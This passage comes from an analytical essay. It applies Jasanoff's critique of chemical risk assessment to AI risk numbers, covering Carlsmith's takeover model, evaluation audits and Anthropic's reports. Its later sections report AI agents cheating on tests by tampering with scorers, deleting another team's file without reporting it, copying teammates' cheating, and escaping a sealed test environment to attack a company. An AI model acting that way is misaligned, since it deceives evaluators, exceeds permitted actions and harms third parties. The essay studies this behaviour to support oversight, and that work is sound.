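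According to a group of scientists, in comments posted by the University of California, San Francisco, the agency under the second Trump administration proposed to revise three documents covering the health hazards, the risk calculations and whether the risk is unreasonable. The main new assumption is a threshold. According to The Guardian's *Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules*, the agency relied heavily on some human studies from as far back as 1987. The new position matches the work of the toxicologist Rory Conolly, whose early papers the Institute funded and whose 2023 paper the American Chemistry Council funded.

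Those 1987 studies and Conolly's 2023 paper all predate the 2024 assessment, so the agency seems to have reweighed existing evidence more than it relied on new evidence. Conolly believes the agency never thoroughly considered the 2023 paper, which would be a scientific reason to look again. He supports the new position, but told the newspaper, "I do have to wonder how they got there." Industry funding and a change of president are good reasons to check the work carefully, but they don't show that the threshold is wrong or that politics produced it. Decades earlier, the DNA measurements had already given scientists reasons to doubt the straight line.

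### Why the estimates are not arbitrary

The formaldehyde case illustrates that nobody can estimate a low-dose risk without making judgments, and that those judgments can be political. But an assessor can't defend every number equally well, because the evidence still rules out many of them.

Suppose that cancer in the rats rose in a straight line from zero to 50% at 14.3 parts per million. Then about 20% of the rats at 5.6 parts per million should have developed it, or 41 of 210. Only two did. No assessor can keep that straight line across the tested range, whether they work for a union or a chemical company. (The EPA's multistage model can fit such data because it curves at high doses.)

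The evidence allows more disagreement at 2 parts per million. Finding no tumours in 210 rats is compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.4%, so one assessor can reasonably believe that this dose is below a threshold and carries no risk, while another believes it carries a small one. But neither can reasonably believe the risk is 10%, since that would have produced about 21 tumours.

Some of the judgments in a risk estimate are better than others. If an agency publishes its default assumptions in advance, as the National Research Council advised in 1983, they are harder to change in favour of a particular company. Jasanoff does not treat estimates as arbitrary. In *Songlines* she calls the quantification of uncertainty "an important and powerful method of organising what is known", and her general advice is to use formal analysis with caution.

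### Insulated experts or open deliberation

If risk estimates are useful but depend on judgment, one option is to have people with better judgment make them. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued for this in lectures at Harvard in 1992. According to Jasanoff, Breyer thought that agencies had tunnel vision and spent enormous sums on negligible risks, that irrational public fears had too much influence on the agenda, and that political pressure and badly designed institutions produced inconsistent results.

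Numbers make such inconsistencies visible. If one rule costs $50 million for every death it prevents and another costs $1 million, spending $100 million on the second would prevent 100 deaths instead of 2. The estimates don't have to be very accurate, since the cheaper rule would still prevent more deaths per dollar if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. A regulator who refuses to calculate is still choosing between the rules, but without knowing how many more deaths one would prevent than the other.

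Breyer wanted a prestigious and somewhat independent group inside the executive branch, with broad authority to make risk decisions more consistent across the government. He answered the complaint that this was undemocratic by arguing that people come to trust institutions that do their jobs well. His example was the American military, which regained public confidence in the 1980s.

I think this argument is strong when the differences in cost are larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. It is weaker for low-dose cancer risks, where two curves that fit the same data can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

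Jasanoff replies that people disagree about what counts as success, so good performance won't necessarily create trust. She adds that the EPA's history is evidence against insulation, because the agency could not regain authority through outside scientific advice without also making that advice more open. The closed formaldehyde meetings fit this account, though Breyer could fairly answer that a political appointee meeting with industry is not the independent group he had in mind.

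Lynn's interviews raise a harder problem for Breyer, because experts protected from politicians still have their own views, and whoever appoints the group may largely decide whether it believes in thresholds. When a chemical industry association proposed a central board of scientists in 1983 to review agencies' risk assessments, the epidemiologist Alice Whittemore objected that it "would ensure that a scientist's values would drive the decision."

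Breyer also cited a diagram by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues showing that people worry more about unfamiliar risks than the statistics warrant. In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science*, however, Slovic argues that the public is not irrational, that emotion influences scientists' judgments too, and that whoever defines "risk" controls which solution looks rational. These are good reasons to doubt that people would trust an insulated group, but they don't answer Breyer's complaint about priorities, because regulators could still spend the money on the wrong rules under a more open process.

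In 1996 the National Research Council proposed combining analysis with deliberation. Officials, scientists and affected people would discuss what to analyse before anyone calculated a risk, and could return to that question later. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of the council's report, describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely low-income, African American city of about 40,000 people. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites when a soil decontamination plant was proposed. The state offered to calculate the extra risk from the new plant. Community representatives thought it unfair to add to the pollution residents already breathed, and the regional EPA office agreed to study the city's combined pollution instead. Both studies require scientific analysis, but scientists could not have decided by themselves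 which one to do.

*Technologies of Humility* turns this approach into four questions for any project that would change society: what is its purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can we know? Jasanoff meant them to complement predictive methods such as risk assessment.

These questions bring out facts about formaldehyde that a single risk estimate hides. The foam was meant to save energy, so the alternatives include other kinds of insulation. It often went into mobile or factory-built homes, where elderly or poor residents may not have shared the manufacturers' view of its benefits. The EPA's figures also put average exposure for biology instructors and students at 8.3 parts per million, above the level at which two rats developed cancer, although students would have breathed it for far less time. As for how we can know, the large worker study reported little evidence that formaldehyde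 caused cancer deaths, while critics pointed to an excess of lung cancer in the same data.

The questions do not determine whose answer should prevail when people disagree. Jasanoff acknowledges that participation may come too late, that people may lack the knowledge or money to take part, and that openness can make a dispute worse. In *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (1996), she describes a 2,000-page EPA assessment of dioxin that took nearly three years and left people still asking whether the agency was sure.

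The same essay describes a dispute that did end. A power company and the Atomic Energy Commission had built rival models of how a plant at Storm King Mountain, in New York, would affect striped bass in the Hudson River. Their scientists kept refining the models but still disagreed. Eventually the two sides agreed to focus on short-term harm, which they could check against counts of fish. They then reached roughly similar conclusions, but only by setting aside the long-term effects they had been arguing about.

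## What her argument implies for numerical estimates of AI risk

In April 2024, on the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff said that after decades of studying risk she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is." People linked AI to extinction but gave very little detail about how it would happen, while they described the promised benefits much more specifically. She wondered whether they imagined AI systems taking over nuclear arsenals, or people losing the capacity to think. She also asked who would be responsible for monitoring AI, since societies chronically fail to invest in monitoring.

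In an August 2026 interview, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (Farrar, 2026), Jasanoff offered seven questions for judging how experts reach their conclusions. The questions include who posed the problem the experts worked on, what evidence they used, who oversees or criticises them, and how they settle disagreements. She added that intellectual property rights close off many areas of knowledge to the public. Her research on risk estimates was about chemicals, so applying it to AI is an inference, but anyone can ask these questions about an AI estimate.

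### Judgments, path models and tests

Numbers about AI risk come from personal judgment, from models that multiply probabilities along a path to harm, and from counting failures in tests.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. Jasanoff's complaint applies well to a figure like this, which can draw on everything a person knows but doesn't specify how extinction would happen. Two people could both say 10% while one fears a takeover by AI systems and the other an engineered pandemic.

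Her argument applies less well to path models, some of which existed before she spoke. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered one route to catastrophe by 2070 and estimated the probability of each of its six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
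| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% (the maximum) |
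| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 1.6%** | **about 12.7%** |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Shifting every input by ten percentage points changes the answer about eightfold, and there is little evidence on whether the third step should be 30% or 50%. The model lets people locate their disagreement, since someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build knows which row to change. But it leaves out other routes, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, just as an assessment of formaldehyde alone leaves out the dust that workers breathe with it.

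Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled a harm that people can at least partly count. They built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how AI changes four inputs: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does. If AI raised each input by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated the inputs from AI systems' scores on two benchmarks. This step resembles extrapolating from rats to people, because someone has to judge what success on a benchmark task implies about attacks on real companies.

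### What a cheating rate measures

Failure rates in tests seem more reliable, because evaluators can count the failures. In December 2026 a security company published the first results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often 20 AI models cheated on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the tests. They keep the items private to keep them out of training data, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the tasks are. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and publishes the results for each environment, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

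Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A careless but honest engineer might do the same, so whether this is cheating depends on the definition.

Other evaluators have met the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reported. When AISI asked the models about it, they often described the actions as allowed, and the institute thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that evaluators usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable.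 Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

The reported rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Since the models succeeded in 41.5% of all runs, and did so without cheating in 26.1%, successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs. An earlier government audit of Cybench, a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. Barrett and colleagues used Cybench scores as inputs, so if cheating inflates those scores, their model will overestimate the AI systems' capabilities.

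Gray Swan averages the rates for its 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in about a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The relevant rate would be 100% for a company that did only that kind of task and zero for a company that never did it. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but no company's work is divided equally among Gray Swan's scenarios.

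The published margins of error don't solve this problem. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Such an interval can reflect the limited number of runs, but not the chance that the scenarios are unlike the work people actually give agents.

Ordinary use also differs from a test in ways that can change the rate of cheating. Kouremetis found that a strict warning cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models the warnings increased it. Teammates can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If agents increasingly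 work in teams, a rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low.

The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved, and its AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. These reports don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because nobody has verified them and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

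Gray Swan lists cheating under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. This is another extrapolation, from small tasks to disasters, though some evidence supports it. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal also cites Anthropic researchers, who found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. So cheating is a plausible sign of a hazard, but nobody has measured how the chance of a catastrophe changes with the cheating rate. A model that cheats ten times as often isn't necessarily ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

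The comparison between models is still informative, because all 20 took the same test and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too wide to be luck. A buyer with similar tasks has good reason to prefer the model at 0.8%, at least if cheating is the main concern. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent.

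### Who can check a company's estimate

Outsiders can rerun a test on a public model, but many important judgments about AI risk depend on what happens inside a company. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, review several of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose size and framing made it weak evidence.

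The next report, in August, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for an estimate of 1.2.

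In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning line.

METR based this estimate on unusually deep access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

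Readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company would give evaluators deep access and let them share their conclusions.

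This is a serious reason, because if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was measuring. Withholding it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. Anyone who disliked the EPA's formaldehyde estimate could fit a different curve to the published rat counts, but with Anthropic the public has to trust METR, much as the British public once had to trust its civil servants.

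METR had some protection, because it could reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked under worse terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto that whole review, though it made no redactions. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so there was less to redact. In an earlier pilot with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators found no important redactions beyond those they noted.

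Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A second team with the same access, working separately from METR, would also help, because readers who can't see the evidence could still see whether both teams drew the same conclusion from it.

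### Probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for these numbers. No past cases resemble extinction by AI, so forecasters can't estimate its probability the way an insurer estimates the chance of a car accident. They also have no theory of AI catastrophe comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, so they must rely on subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

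Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and similarly concluded that existential risk scenarios can be judged only for plausibility, since nobody can prove or disprove them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to surveys that ask researchers for a probability of extinction, because they think these surveys hide uncertainty and exclude other ways of framing the problem. In their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

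That result shows how much the framing matters, but it doesn't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also dates from the summer of 2024, when AI was far less capable.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to judge the size of the risk even if nobody gives a number. A government acts as if the risk of extinction were small when it does nothing about it, and as if it were large when it halts AI development. People are also easier to hold to a number than to a phrase, and they can learn from a numerical forecast that turns out wrong. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), report that American intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility".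 When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, made some of the largest errors. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

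Being right about AI capabilities does not make someone right about extinction. In Carlsmith's model, fast progress mainly affects the first row, and raising that row from 65% to 100% moves the total from about 5% to about 8%. The rest depends on whether developers can make powerful systems safe and whether people can stop unsafe ones. Benchmark forecasts barely test anyone's judgment about either question. Faster progress might well make both tasks harder by leaving less time, but this needs its own argument.

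Scoring doesn't work well for extinction either. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A common scoring rule squares the error. If humanity survives, the two forecasts will score 0.00001 and 0.0009, a trivial difference given that a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. Forecasters can answer hundreds of questions about ordinary rare events and see how many come true, but they can't do this for extinction because it is a single event.

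Todd's results give reason to doubt low estimates that relied on slow progress, but they don't confirm the high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 3% estimate of AI risk can't support the decisions that an insurer's 3% can. That is a reason to avoid writing rules that depend on the exact figure, but not to keep the figures private. Policymakers can learn more from the steps behind the figures than from the figures themselves, and researchers can test some of those steps.

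### Europe, the United States and the 1986 pattern

In Jasanoff's 1986 comparison, Americans regulated carcinogens publicly, while Europeans did so more in private. The US federal government and the European Union have nearly reversed these roles in regulating AI.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and places legal duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet those duties. Roughly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it, in working groups whose chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Companies that follow the code estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms, in numbers or in words. Some of the older style remains, since companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and the public may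 get only a summary.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

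On this evidence, the federal system is now the more closed and informal of the two. The country as a whole is more mixed, since California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Ziosi (2026) examines the Act's first year in *Trust but Verify*.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a lasting political culture made American regulation open, because the culture behind the hearings of the 1970s should not have produced the opposite five decades later. Legal structure explains the change more easily, since the threat of lawsuits was a large part of why American agencies published their reasoning about carcinogens. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review, and a voluntary arrangement gives opponents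 little to challenge in court. With the threat of lawsuits largely gone, American officials behaved much like the European officials Jasanoff had described.

One good defense of the cultural explanation is that the comparison is between unlike cases. The United States has always handled weapons technology in secret, so officials may have moved AI from one American tradition to another. The cultural question would then be why Americans came to see AI as a matter of national security while Europeans treated it more as a product to regulate. This fits the evidence from biotechnology, where culture seemed to explain what each country considered a danger.

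*The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (Jasanoff, 2022) gives the other answer. It argues that experts must conform to their own society's ways of testing public knowledge to be broadly accepted. On this view, a government can adopt a closed procedure, but its public may not trust the results. This view can be tested. If it is right, we would expect Americans to press for disclosure through lawsuits, Congress and state laws like California's more than Europeans press to see the reports that companies send to the AI Office.
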